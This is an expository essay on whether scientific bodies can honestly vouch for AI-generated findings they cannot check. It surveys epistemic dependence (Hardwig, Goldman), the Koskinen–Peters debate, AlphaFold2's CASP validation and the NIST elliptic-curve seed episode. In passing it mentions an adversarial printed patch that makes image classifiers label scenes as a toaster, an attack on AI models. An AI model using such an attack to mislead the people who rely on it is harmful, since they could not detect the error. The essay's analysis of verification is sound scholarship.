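# Vouching for AI Findings the Signatory Cannot Independently Verify

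## What does signing for a finding promise, and why might the signatory be unable to check it?

To vouch for a finding is to say publicly that others may rely on it, and to accept responsibility for saying so. The signatory is the person or body whose name is on the finding. Much organised knowledge depends on vouching. Banks build on encryption methods published by standards agencies, and engineers use geological surveys' catalogues of past earthquakes to decide how strong a hospital must be. Most people who rely on a signatory's name are in no position to redo the work.

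People who rely on a signed finding tend to assume that the signatory has checked it, even if they have not. AI makes that assumption less safe. Scientific and professional bodies now receive AI-generated proofs, data analyses and predictions that none of their members has verified and, in some cases, none could. Whether such a body can honestly sign anyway depends a good deal on what it thinks it is promising by signing.

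### Four promises in one signature

Seismologists now use deep-learning models to pick out the arrivals of earthquake waves in continuous recordings, and build catalogues from the picks. A geological survey that signs for such a catalogue may be promising that the finding is true, meaning that these earthquakes happened at the listed places and times. It may be promising only that there is good evidence for each entry or, weaker still, that its staff followed a stated procedure. *The Human Guarantee*, an open letter from early-career geoscientists (Zaccagnino, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), lists what a sensible procedure would include: consistency checks across recording stations, comparison with catalogues that people have reviewed, and inspection by eye of the waveforms, including stretches where the model picked nothing. Or the survey may be promising to correct the catalogue, or compensate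 those who relied on it, if an entry proves wrong.

A reader who sees the survey's name will probably assume it is making all four promises, but a body can keep some of them while breaking others. If a body signs 1,000 findings, each on evidence that makes it 95% likely to be true, about 50 of them will be false. The body will have broken its word about those 50 if it promised that the findings were true, but not if it promised that the evidence was good.

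Scientists do not usually claim to promise truth. Zaccagnino and colleagues hold that whoever signs a paper accepts responsibility for the integrity of its methods, evidence and conclusions, but that authorship cannot guarantee that every conclusion will remain correct, and that peer reviewers cannot guarantee correctness either. On this account, authors owe defensible procedures and an honest statement of the uncertainty. Taking responsibility for a conclusion without guaranteeing it involves some tension. This is most naturally resolved by reading the signature as a promise about evidence and procedure, together with a duty to respond if the conclusion proves wrong.

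The promise about procedure is easy to overrate. *Ethical LLM-Assisted Research* (2026), a proposed framework for researchers who delegate work to language models, distinguishes completing the required checks, which establishes that somebody performed them, from judging whether the result is valid. In the earthquake catalogue, for example, a survey could confirm every pick the model made and still put an epicentre in the wrong place, because the location also depends on where the stations stand and how fast waves travel through the rock between them.

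*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) describes a more general version of the problem. It distinguishes the claim (what the author states), the artefact (what somebody runs, such as a statistical script) and the verdict (what the tool reports). A well-tested tool gives a reliable verdict about the artefact. If the script leaves out a third of the patients the claim covers, the verdict is still correct, but about a different claim.

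### Answerability and liability

Signing for a finding mixes two kinds of responsibility, answerability and liability. Signatories are answerable for a claim if it is proper to ask them for reasons for it and they can give those reasons. They are liable if they must bear the losses or penalties when the claim proves wrong, whether or not they could give reasons for it.

Suppose an engineer certifies the load calculation for a bridge, and an insurer covers the engineer's mistakes. If the bridge cracks, the insurer pays, but it would be odd to ask the insurer why the calculation had seemed sound, since it never did the calculation and may employ nobody who could. The engineer can explain the calculation line by line but loses no money. The party liable for a mistake can therefore be different from the one answerable for the work.

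The distinction matters here because a body with a large enough reserve fund can accept liability for almost anything. It could sign for the output of a system it does not understand at all and pay whenever the output fails. People who had lost money would get it back, but they would still not know whether to rely on the next finding or what had gone wrong with the last. They would need reasons for that, and a reserve fund does not provide them. Philosophers disagree, however, about how much of the reasoning a body must hold itself before it counts as able to answer for a finding.

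### Why a check may be out of reach

Sometimes the only obstacle is time. In October 2026 OpenAI released 719 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts, which Eigner and colleagues note is more than human referees can read in any reasonable time. At two weeks per manuscript, a single referee would need about 28 years. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) uses the term "verification debt" for the checking that somebody must still complete before anyone can rely on a result. This debt builds up when researchers carry unexamined AI output into later work. It does not make a result false, but it leaves the basis for relying on it incomplete.

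The position paper *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026) argues that polished prose, figures and equations have become easy to produce, so a paper's appearance is a weaker guide to its reliability than it used to be. A body that lacks the time and money to check everything therefore also has more trouble deciding what to check. More time and money would solve this problem, at least in principle.

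Having the records would not be enough if the signing body lacked the skill to check them. Philosophers call a person epistemically dependent when they have good reason to believe something only because someone or something else holds the evidence. The dependence is opaque when the person also lacks the expertise to check the work they rely on. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, treats opaque dependence as a normal condition of collaborative research, where a scientist often could not check a colleague's contribution even with access to every file. A body is better placed than an individual because it needs only one competent member, or one competent outsider it can hire.

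A signatory may have the skill, time and money to check a finding and still be unable to because somebody is withholding the system or the data. Zaccagnino and colleagues point out that the companies behind proprietary models set the conditions of access and choose the training methods. A signatory that cannot rerun the model or see its training data has to trust the developer's description. Disclosure would fix this if the records still exist.

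The remaining obstacle is different, because neither money, nor training, nor disclosure would remove it: no human being could follow the process by which the finding came about. The standard account comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. In Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, there are two definitions:

- A process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if, at t, it has some epistemically relevant elements that X does not know.
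- It is *essentially* epistemically opaque to X if a being with X's nature could never know every one of those elements.

The definition of essential opacity omits the time t because this kind of opacity comes from X's nature and will not end, whereas ordinary opacity may end once X reads the manual.

Humphreys argued that the computations in computer simulations are so fast and complex that no person or group could in practice reproduce or understand them. To show why a complete record would not help, he borrowed an example from the physicist Steven Weinberg. A computer that tracked every molecule in a glass of water would produce a mountain of tape, and nobody could find the turbulence in it. Koskinen extends the claim to machine-learning systems, which are black boxes to their developers as well as their users. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) qualifies this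 extension by locating the opacity in the trained network. Nobody can survey all the factors that govern the network's behaviour, but the training method is well understood, and students write its main algorithm as an exercise.

The definition doesn't make clear what counts as an "epistemically relevant element", as Beisbart (2021) points out in *Opacity thought through*. If the elements are large chunks of the computation, such as the state of the simulated climate in each year, a scientist can inspect them all, and the simulation is not opaque. If they are single additions, there are far too many to inspect, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant. The philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek have proposed a fix, which Beisbart restates roughly as saying that a process is opaque if people cannot check its correctness by hand. This avoids the problem because the whole computation is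 too long to check, however it is divided. The classic example from mathematics is the proof of the four-colour theorem (that four colours are enough for any map if no two neighbouring regions may match), which needed a computer to go through more than 1,000 configurations.

Beisbart accepts that simulations are opaque in this sense but finds the repair too narrow. He proposes that a method is opaque to the extent that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. Both versions are useful to a signatory because they bear on different promises. A body that cannot check a computation by hand may have trouble promising that the result is correct, while one that cannot understand why the result arose may have trouble giving reasons for it, even if it is confident that the result is right.

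### Hard to find, easy to confirm

A body can sometimes check what an opaque system produces. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) argues that a network's opacity is often irrelevant to whether a claim is justified. If the network only suggests where to look, and scientists then establish the claim by other means, nobody needs to know how the suggestion arose. Opacity becomes a problem when the network's output is itself the claim. Eigner and colleagues describe a similar favourable case, in which an untrusted system finds the answer and a small, trusted program verifies it. An error by the untrusted system can then make the check fail, but it cannot make a false statement pass.

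An episode from October 2026 shows how well this can work. In 2000 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a set of elliptic curves for use in digital signatures, which now protect much of the internet. Each curve over a prime field has an equation of the form

$$y^2 = x^3 - 3x + b \pmod p$$

and the suspicion, as Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, explains, concerned the choice of *b*. Nearly any value should be secure, as far as anyone knows, but someone with inside knowledge might in principle pick one that is not. NIST's safeguard was to derive *b* by scrambling a published 20-byte "seed" with a hash function, a procedure that is easy to run forwards and impractical to reverse. Anybody could confirm that *b* came from the seed. Nobody could say where the seed came from. The National Security Agency (NSA) had provided the seeds,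 in the words of Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), "with no explanation or justification", and an agency that could try enough seeds might have searched for one that gave a weak curve. The worry was not absurd, since the NSA did put a backdoor into a different standard, a random number generator.

NIST could not settle the matter when the cryptographer Steve Weis asked it, under freedom-of-information law, for the source material behind its recommendation. *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters*, Weis's follow-up message, quotes NIST's September 2019 reply that it had no responsive documents. This was only a partial failure of answerability, because NIST could have pointed to years in which researchers had attacked the curves without success, which is a decent reason to think them secure. But it could not say why it had published these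 numbers and not others. The closest thing to an explanation came from Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee, who recalled hashing a joke phrase along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", which people spent years trying to find.

There was no such phrase, because the NSA had used an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock. *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee put the problem to an internal research version of the company's model Claude, without mentioning the phrase theory, and had this answer in under 30 minutes. Outsiders could not use the model or retrace its reasoning, so the *process* was both withheld from them and opaque to them.

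Neither prevented a check. The engineer Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the answer in 2023, wrote his own version of the algorithm to test the claim, as he describes in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026). The program feeds a timestamp to the generator, reads 20 bytes at a time, and tries each string as a seed until one gives a valid curve. Given the timestamp 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, it reaches the seed of P-256, one of the NIST curves, on the 1,842nd string. Six timestamps together reproduce ten published seeds.

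A rough calculation shows that the generator's ten matches are very unlikely to be accidental. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, and the longest of these searches ran to about 7,000 strings, which makes fewer than 2³⁹ strings in all. There are 2¹⁶⁰ possible 20-byte strings. If the generator had nothing to do with the seeds, the chance of matching any given one by accident would be below one in 10³⁶.

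Even so, a careful signatory would have to say which claim it was confirming. Valsorda's program finds about twice as many valid seeds as NIST and its sister standard published, and he has no good explanation for the missing half. So the origin of the seeds is certain, but the exact selection rule is not. The security conclusion is narrower still, because it rules out only the one concrete method of sabotage that critics had described. That method needed about 2⁷⁰ options, and Valsorda finds that the NSA had about 2³⁰, even if it could freely choose any second in 1997–98 and any of the first 16 suitable candidates. People still rely on the record of failed attacks as evidence that the curves have no other weakness.

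The episode also suggests what harm can follow when a signatory cannot answer. According to Valsorda, specialists had no serious worries about the curves before October 2026. The curves turned out to be fine, but Cook reports that suspicion had held back their adoption. Robinson (2026), writing in *A Good Day for Cryptography* for the non-profit that received the bounty, describes how such doubt erodes trust in shared infrastructure.

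Many findings have no such shortcut. A forecast of rare, large earthquakes has no published 20-byte string to match, and decades may pass before events provide evidence for or against it. A body that signs for such a finding relies on something less than a full check. It might cite the system's track record, meaning its past results on questions whose answers somebody later checked. It might commission a process audit, which examines how the finding was produced instead of whether it is true. It might do a spot check, fully verifying a sample of the findings or some parts of a single one. For mathematics and some software, it might use a machine-checked proof, written in a formal language such as Lean so that a small program can check every step. People must still judge whether the formal statement is the one they meant to sign.

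## How do human experts rely on work they cannot check?

Scientists relied on work they could not check long before AI. Physicists use detectors they could not build, and doctors prescribe drugs based on trials whose statistics they could not redo. If organizations can honestly sign for findings like these, being unable to check a finding does not by itself rule out signing for it. We then need to consider what else the human arrangement provides.

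### Knowing through other people

*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) gave the problem its standard form. In its example, a cancer researcher has evidence that the drug laetrile does not cure cancer. A patient has never seen the studies but has good reason to think that the researcher has done the necessary research. Hardwig argues that the patient then has good reason to believe that laetrile does not work, even if the patient could not carry out the studies, judge their quality or understand them. Denying this would mean calling a large share of the beliefs in any complex society irrational. It would also mean accepting that people become less rational as knowledge grows, because each person can check a smaller part of it.

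Hardwig thinks B has a reason to believe the claim, but that this reason is not evidence for it, since the case against laetrile is no stronger after B hears of A's work than before. B can ask another expert whether A is any good, but this only makes the chain of reliance longer. The chain can't support the belief unless it ends with someone who has the evidence.

Experts often rely on work they cannot check, even within their own field. Hardwig's example is a 1983 particle-physics paper by 99 authors that measured how readily high-energy light produces "charmed" particles. William Bugg, one of the authors, told Hardwig that making and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data perhaps another 50. The team then split into five regional groups, which went through more than two million photographs to find 47 charm events. One group spent about 60 person-years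 analyzing roughly a third of the data. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. All of them were experimentalists, so none could have made any changes to theory that the result might require, and most theorists could not have run the experiment.

Hardwig reduces such cases to five people and four claims, *m*, *n*, *o* and *p*:

- A knows that *m*.
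- B knows that *n*.
- C knows that A knows that *m*, and that if *m*, then *o*.
- D knows that B knows that *n*, that C knows that *o*, and that if *n* and *o*, then *p*.
- E knows that D knows that *p*.

Nobody here has all the evidence for *p*. Hardwig sees two ways to avoid concluding that nobody knows it. Perhaps D and E know *p* vicariously, without the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding the claim. Or perhaps only the group knows *p*, and its members can say "we know" but not "I know". Hardwig suggests group knowledge may be easier to accept, because it keeps the old idea that whoever knows something must understand it and have the evidence.

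A scientific body could appeal to either idea, signing based on what a trusted outsider knows or saying that its members collectively know what none of them knows alone. But Hardwig excuses E from having the evidence only because other people have it.

### Is indirect evidence enough?

Some philosophers think Hardwig made the situation sound stranger than it is. In *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, Almassi (2007) argues that B's good reason to think A has good reasons is itself evidence, for B, that the claim is true. This seems right on an ordinary understanding of evidence. A competent researcher is more likely to report that laetrile fails if it does fail, so the report should raise B's confidence. The report would add nothing for someone who already had A's data, but B doesn't have them. Hardwig partly anticipated the objection, replying in a footnote that most of his argument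 needs only the premise that B's reasons depend on A's.

If indirect evidence counts, individuals may be able to know what experts tell them without any appeal to vicarious or group knowledge. Miller, in *Why (Some) Knowledge Is the Property of a Community*, replies that having some evidence is not the same as having enough for knowledge. His example is the 1919 eclipse expeditions, with which the astronomer Arthur Eddington tested Einstein's general relativity by measuring how far the sun bends starlight. Miller follows the scholars John Earman and Clark Glymour, who argue that Eddington discarded 18 photographic plates from Brazil without a scientific reason, and that the results would otherwise have favoured Newton. (Daniel Kennefick has disputed this.)

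Miller imagines two newspaper readers, Jekyll and Hyde, in two versions of history. Both see the same headline and correctly believe that Einstein was right. In Jekyll's world, Eddington's team did the experiment properly, while in Hyde's, Eddington threw out the inconvenient plates. Miller holds that Jekyll knows Einstein was right and Hyde does not, although they have exactly the same evidence. The difference must lie in the evidence other people have.

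An individualist could deny that Jekyll knows, since he would have believed the headline anyway. Miller answers that scientists fairly often announce results on inadequate evidence, and that much of what people ordinarily count as knowledge is therefore like Jekyll's belief. But the more often scientists do this, the less reason anyone has to believe a headline.

A signatory does not have to settle what counts as knowledge. The individualists are right that a body can have good grounds for signing for a result on the word of a reliable laboratory. But if asked why the result holds, the body would answer that the laboratory reported it, and it would give that same answer in Jekyll's world and in Hyde's. To find out which world it was in, it would have to go to the people with the plates.

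### Choosing whom to believe

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks what indirect evidence a novice can get, especially when two experts disagree. He lists five sources:

- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against their rivals';
- agreement from other experts;
- appraisals of the experts by people who can judge expertise, including formal credentials;
- evidence of the experts' interests and biases;
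- the experts' past track records.

For some AI findings, every human is a novice, so it matters which of these sources would still work without a human expert to consult.

Arguments would lose most of their value as evidence of expertise if nobody could tell whether an answer really met an objection. Novices can seldom judge an expert's premises, but Goldman thinks they can notice when one side answers every objection and the other does not, and take this as a sign of greater expertise. That sign is already shaky among humans, because skilled debaters can seem better informed than they are.

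A degree or licence shows that established authorities were satisfied with the holder's methods and grasp of the basic facts, so credentials would be worthless where no such authorities exist.

Agreement is more complicated, because its value depends on independence. Let *H* be the claim, and let *X* and *Y* stand for the first and second expert's believing it. Goldman measures the support that the two beliefs give to *H* with a likelihood ratio:

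$$\frac{P(X \text{ and } Y \mid H)}{P(X \text{ and } Y \mid \text{not-}H)} = \frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not-}H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X \text{ and } H)}{P(Y \mid X \text{ and not-}H)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the support from the first expert alone, and the last is the support the second expert adds. If the second expert is just as likely to agree with the first when *H* is false as when it is true, the last fraction equals 1 and the agreement adds no support.

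Suppose a novice thinks a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and each expert endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. One endorsement raises the probability to 80%. A second, fully independent endorsement raises it to about 94%, but endorsements from disciples who copy the first expert leave it at 80%, however many there are. Two AI systems trained on much the same data might agree because they share a mistake, and a novice would have trouble telling whether they do.

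Experts' interests and track records are the most reliable evidence for someone who cannot check their work. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader can use that information without understanding oncology. However, information about interests mainly gives reasons for doubt, since a source with no motive to mislead may still be incompetent.

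A track record can give a positive reason to believe someone. Goldman considers it perhaps the novice's best source of evidence, provided that a novice can later test some of the expert's answers. It also strengthens the other sources, because novices who can confirm a few experts this way can reasonably extend some confidence to people those experts have trained or recommended.

### What keeps colleagues reliable

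In a second paper, *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig argued that relying on colleagues means relying on their character as well as their skill. The University of Notre Dame's *Epistemic Trust* explains that trusting another scientist means trusting them to be knowledgeable and truthful.

How much scientists must take on trust depends partly on what they could check themselves. In *Opaque and Translucent Epistemic Dependence in Collaborative Scientific Practice* (2014), the philosopher Susann Wagenknecht calls a scientist's dependence on a colleague translucent if the scientist has the expertise to do and assess the colleague's work, and opaque if not. A chemist who leaves a routine measurement to another chemist is translucently dependent on that colleague, but may be opaquely dependent on the group's statistician. Many cases fall in between, such as that of a chemist who has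 taken a couple of statistics courses and will catch some of the statistician's mistakes but miss others.

Research groups also find ways to rely less on trust. Miller and Freiman's *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour* describes Wagenknecht's fieldwork with an interdisciplinary team, whose members questioned one another about their work and judged colleagues by how well they answered. Such questioning can help even when the dependence is opaque, because a chemist who cannot redo the statistics may still notice an evasive or contradictory answer. The team members also looked at formal indicators, such as a post at a prestigious institution or papers in leading journals, although it is uncertain how closely these track reliability.

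Science also has more general safeguards, though none is very strict. Training gives colleagues shared methods and standards. Documentation lets people re-examine a result much later, and scholars were still arguing over Eddington's plates 90 years after the eclipse. Hardwig says scientists repeat each other's experiments only when the result is important and something seems fishy about it. A better measurement may still expose a poor one, and Bugg expected another group to improve considerably on his team's technique within three years.

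Peer reviewers mostly judge the written paper, so invented data can get past them. Co-authors are closer to the work but may not check the data either. Machery (2025), in *Science Without Trust*, notes that the collaborators of scientists who committed fraud had rarely checked the datasets they were using. Machery quotes a senior researcher who stopped reviewing a postdoc's original data after some exciting early results, and later discovered that the postdoc had been making up the data.

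Sanctions ought to discourage unreliable work. Bertolotti (2017), in *Science-Like Gossip, or Gossip-Like Science?*, observes that someone who leads an important research programme and gets it wrong will not be prosecuted but may not find another job. One model treats collaboration as a repeated game in which researchers reward reliable colleagues and punish unreliable ones. Miller and Freiman report the objections that some exchanges happen only once, some victims never learn that a colleague has deceived them, and junior researchers are in no position to retaliate. Hardwig (1991) argued that institutional penalties for fraud are often absent or ineffective, and so cannot explain why researchers are trustworthy; if that is right, their trustworthiness depends a good deal on their character.

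Machery thinks scientists can do without trust, if trust means assuming that colleagues have good reasons for what they report. They need only assume that colleagues can have good reasons and are trying to, much as a baseball manager picks a hitter who will miss more often than not. They should then check the work, a policy Machery sums up as "Rely on, and verify." This is good advice where dependence is translucent, as it presumably was for the senior researcher, who had reviewed the postdoc's data before. It is less help to a chemist with a statistician's model, because the chemist would have to find another statistician to check it and rely on that one instead.

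### Many authors, and nobody to answer for the whole

*Consortium Authorship*, an article on the ethics of large collaborations, describes the expectation that authors will be accountable for all aspects of the work, not just their own contributions. This may be impossible in some medical research. In *Author TBD*, the philosopher Kukla argues that the decentralised, interdisciplinary studies that form medicine's gold standard are "in an important sense unauthored". Kukla therefore sees ghostwriting, in which academics put their names to papers someone else wrote, as an extension of accepted practice.

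Kukla and the philosophers Bryce Huebner and Eric Winsberg trace part of the problem to judgement calls made in many places by people with different interests and values. Suppose 60 hospitals test a heart drug, and each has to decide whether borderline cases of chest pain count as heart attacks. Doctors who worry most about missing a heart attack will count more of these cases than doctors who worry most about false alarms. According to Miller and Freiman, the philosopher Torsten Wilholt holds that researchers in a field settle such trade-offs by convention. A trial that crosses specialities may involve several conventions. Each doctor can defend the decisions made at one hospital, and the statistician can defend the calculation. But perhaps nobody can say how much the borderline decisions changed the result, in which case nobody can fully answer for the claim that the drug works.

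Bertolotti goes further and argues that when a paper has dozens or hundreds of authors, it no longer makes sense to look for the accountable source of a given claim. That seems too strong for the heart trial, where each record can be traced to a doctor, though no one can put the records together and defend the combined result. Hardwig's physicists may have been better placed to do so, because they met before publication to argue about how to analyse the data. But *Against Authorship*, an essay from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science (BSPS), groups high-energy physics with multi-site trials as research with no unified perspective from which anyone can justify the claims.

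This is a problem for a body that hopes to rely on group knowledge. A group may know something, in Hardwig's sense, if its members hold all the evidence between them. To be answerable, they must also be able to assemble that evidence when asked, and adding signatures does not help them do this.

Kukla doubts that any procedural solution will be easy. Huebner, Kukla and Winsberg argue that accountability in such research requires a model of the collaboration, including the participants' interests and values and how these affect the methods and the result. For the heart trial, the organisers could start by recording how each hospital treated borderline cases, then recalculate the result under stricter and looser rules. They could also ask the doctors to explain their decisions. Koskinen argues that AI breaks the arrangement in which scientists who cannot check a contribution can still turn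 to a person responsible for it.

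## Does reliance on human experts justify reliance on AI?

Koskinen argues that scientists should not treat an AI system as one more colleague whose work they cannot check, because the system cannot be responsible for its work.

### Koskinen's argument

Koskinen relies on a distinction between trust and reliance that goes back to the philosopher Annette Baier. A friend can betray someone's trust. A climbing rope that snaps can only disappoint the climber, although the climber may reasonably feel betrayed by the manufacturer. Her argument then runs roughly as follows:

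1. Scientists often depend on work that they lack the expertise to check.
2. This is acceptable only if they have good grounds to trust the people who did the work, and only agents who can take responsibility for their actions are candidates for trust.
3. Scientists may use an instrument they do not understand, provided that somebody they can trust does understand it and takes responsibility for it.
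4. Many AI systems are essentially opaque, so that nobody, including their developers, can fully understand how they reach their results.
5. Nobody can therefore take full, informed responsibility for these systems, and scientists who depend on them have no suitable person to trust.

Koskinen concludes that philosophers have no satisfactory account of how AI-based science produces knowledge. But she considers AI highly useful and does not tell scientists to stop using it.

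The third premise is meant to explain why instruments never caused this problem before. People who cross a bridge trust its engineers and builders, and scientists who use a microscope trust its designers. They also trust the designers' value judgements. A program that sorts scans into normal and suspicious has to balance missed tumours against false alarms. If a person set that balance, that person can defend it. In a trained network, part of the balance may have emerged from training without anyone choosing it.

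Koskinen considers whether a scientist and an AI system could count as one extended agent, with the scientist responsible for the whole. The philosophers Palermos and Pritchard accept extended agents of this kind if the human would notice when something went wrong. But researchers have designed a small printed patch that makes image classifiers label almost any scene as a toaster. Koskinen says a scientist would probably notice if a classifier called a seagull a toaster, but might miss an equally serious mistake that looked less silly.

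### What does taking responsibility require?

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, thinks this asks too much of a responsible person. Part of his reply is that much of the AI in science is not opaque, and that simpler models such as decision trees often do as well as neural networks when the data come in meaningful categories. A body that has to sign for a result can sometimes avoid the problem by asking for such a model.

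For the remaining cases, Peters distinguishes two things that "taking responsibility" for a system might mean:

- understanding fully how the system works internally, including every relevant element of the computation;
- being able to design, monitor and control the system so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable.

Koskinen's argument depends on the first meaning, which Peters considers untenable. Peters asks the reader to imagine having a three-year-old son. The boy's brain is more complex than any existing AI, and his parents often don't know why he acts as he does. Yet they are responsible if he damages someone's property.

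Developers are answerable for their systems, but mostly in a way that is little help to a signatory. Parents are liable for a window their son breaks and can explain how they supervised him, but if he says there is a fox in the garden, they will not vouch for that until somebody has looked. Koskinen could likewise say that developers can answer for how they built and tested a system, but not for a particular conclusion it reaches.

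Peters also argues that researchers are opaque to themselves. Nobody is aware of all the background assumptions and mental processes behind their own conclusions, as Koskinen accepts. If responsibility required full understanding of the process behind a conclusion, no researcher could take responsibility for any conclusion, which seems absurd.

Koskinen answers this in the original paper. Scientists accept a claim on the basis of a justification that others can examine, not the thinking that led to it, and the two need not be alike. A chemist may guess a reaction mechanism, but still has to produce measurements that support it. If a claim's only support is that an opaque system produced it, there may be no separate justification to examine.

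Peters replies that researchers' stated reasons are often rationalisations after the fact, and that "explainable AI" tools, which produce simplified accounts of why a model gave an output, can supply rationalisations too. This comparison seems weak. The chemist's measurements are evidence about the reaction, so they support the mechanism even if the chemist thought of them afterwards. An account of which inputs most affected a network's output is evidence about the network, and may not even be accurate. *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters's second reply, reports that Koskinen still disagreed in her 2024 response, denying that explainable AI can provide public reasons for an opaque system's outputs and that developers can be epistemically responsible for how such a system processes information.

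Peters is more convincing when he says that developers can "police" a model from outside, much as scientific communities police their members. Anyone with the relevant skills can examine the public evidence that a system usually gets this kind of question right. He also worries that Koskinen's position would excuse companies too easily, since they chose how to build and test their systems. But his second meaning of responsibility includes ensuring that the system is reliable, and developers cannot do that without some way of finding its mistakes. The strength of their case therefore depends on what they can test.

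### AlphaFold2 and reliance without trust

DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. Determining one structure by experiment can take months or years. In *Of Opaque Oracles*, Ortmann (2025) offers AlphaFold2 as a counterexample to Koskinen. Ortmann argues that scientists can have good grounds for relying on the network even though nobody can say everything it learned in training.

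Those grounds come largely from a blind test called CASP, held every two years. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021) explains the procedure. The organisers find proteins whose structures experimenters have solved, or are about to solve, but have not made public. They send the sequences to research groups, which typically have three weeks to return predictions. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental structures.

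In the 2020 round, the main score measured how closely a predicted protein backbone matched the experimental one, with 100 as a perfect match. Experiments also contain errors, so the organisers expected scores to level off at about 90. The best predictions scored above 90 for about two-thirds of the 96 targets. Another group beat AlphaFold2 on only four targets.

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), the developers' own paper, reported a median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms in a blind test, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. The developers also tested the system on 3,144 protein chains that became public after their training data ended, leaving out those too similar to proteins in the training set. The median error was 1.46 ångströms, so the blind-test result does not seem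 to have been a fluke.

One of the three lowest scores was for a piece of a bacterial flagellum, whose shape depends heavily on neighbouring pieces that the organisers had not told participants about. Another was for a protein that moves between several shapes. In the third case, the best predictions fitted the raw experimental data better than the official experimental structure did. Kryshtafovych and colleagues also found only small progress on complexes of several proteins. A body could therefore cite the 2020 results to support a predicted structure for a single protein, but they would be poor support for a prediction of how two proteins fit together.

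Ortmann argues that relying on an opaque system requires reliability, not trust. On this view, it is enough that trustworthy researchers have established the system's reliability for a given context through compelling empirical tests. Somebody still has to trust those researchers, but they understand their own work and can explain it. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who were on the 2020 assessment team, called the result an "astonishing breakthrough" in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021), and a sceptic could ask them how they had reached that judgement.

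This is a good reply to Koskinen's second premise, at least for protein structures. She can still say that no assessor knows why AlphaFold2 predicted a particular structure for a given protein. The counterexample also depends on having many answers that experimenters found independently. Few fields have that many, and forecasters of very large earthquakes do not.

Zakharova, another philosopher who has written about AlphaFold, goes further and argues that the principles it uses can count as scientific knowledge, despite their opacity, if they are properly integrated into collective science. This extends the idea of group knowledge well beyond Hardwig's physics collaboration, whose members held all the evidence between them. On Zakharova's view, a community could know something on the basis of principles that none of its members can state.

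If science never needed trust, Koskinen's argument would fail even without AlphaFold2. Machery thinks reliance is enough, as when a hiker follows directions from a stranger who is not quite sure of the way, but asks again on meeting someone else. Applying this to AI is difficult because Machery's reliance assumes that the source is trying to give good answers. Tests can show whether an AI system is able to give them, but it is unclear what it would mean for a protein-folding program to try. Perhaps a program with no motive to deceive does not need to meet this condition.

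The second difficulty, which is more serious for a signatory, is that relying on someone in Machery's sense gives a person reason to believe only that the answer *might* be right. This is enough for a hiker who can ask again, but a body that vouches for a finding tells other people they may rely on it, and many of them will not ask again.

### Is there a general theory of reliable AI?

Durán and Formanek had developed a more general defence of reliance on opaque computation in 2018, with computer simulations in mind. Their theory, computational reliabilism, builds on Goldman's idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably produces true beliefs. Scientists may rely on an opaque simulation if they can show that it consistently gives reliable results. As Koskinen reports, the theory identifies four kinds of support for this:

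- verification and validation, which means checking that the program computes what its designers intended and that its results agree with measurements;
- robustness analysis, which tests whether the results survive small changes in inputs or assumptions;
- the history of successful and unsuccessful uses;
- expert knowledge about the subject and the methods.

Each of these must itself be reliable. If many of the experimental structures in CASP had been wrong, agreement with them would have been weak evidence that a prediction was accurate.

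Koskinen accepts that this describes scientific practice well but objects that it ignores responsibility and treats trust and reliance as the same thing. Beliefs supported in these four ways could still be justified, but the objection shows that the theory leaves part of a signatory's problem unsolved, because a body also needs people who can present and defend the evidence. CASP's assessors could do that for AlphaFold2, but the four kinds of support do not guarantee that such people will exist in other cases.

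Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, agrees that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, but argues that the reasons are not the ones that apply to instruments or human experts. Duede also argues that past success is not enough by itself, partly because models that perform equally well in tests can behave very differently in use.

Some instruments are reliable because a physical process connects them to what they measure. When a radioactive particle enters a Geiger counter, it sets off a cascade of electrons that the device detects. Users don't need to understand the process. Galileo, for example, kept improving his telescopes when nobody could fully explain how lenses magnified. Duede says a neural network has no such connection to the world, because its output is just a mathematical function of its input.

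Simulations differ from neural networks because scientists know which equations a simulation solves and why the method approximates the solution, even if they could never check all the arithmetic. They can see all the numbers in a neural network, but not what general principles, if any, those numbers implement.

Duede agrees with Hardwig that a chain of reliance on experts must end with someone who has the evidence. A physicist can reasonably accept a theorem because of a mathematician's reputation, but only if somebody can examine the proof. Even if a neural network has reasons for its output, nobody can examine them.

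Galileo's telescope is also a counterexample to Koskinen's third premise, which requires somebody to understand the instrument. She could answer that lenses were only temporarily opaque, since physicists eventually explained them. But astronomers had good grounds for using telescopes before then, so understanding cannot be the only thing that makes an instrument acceptable.

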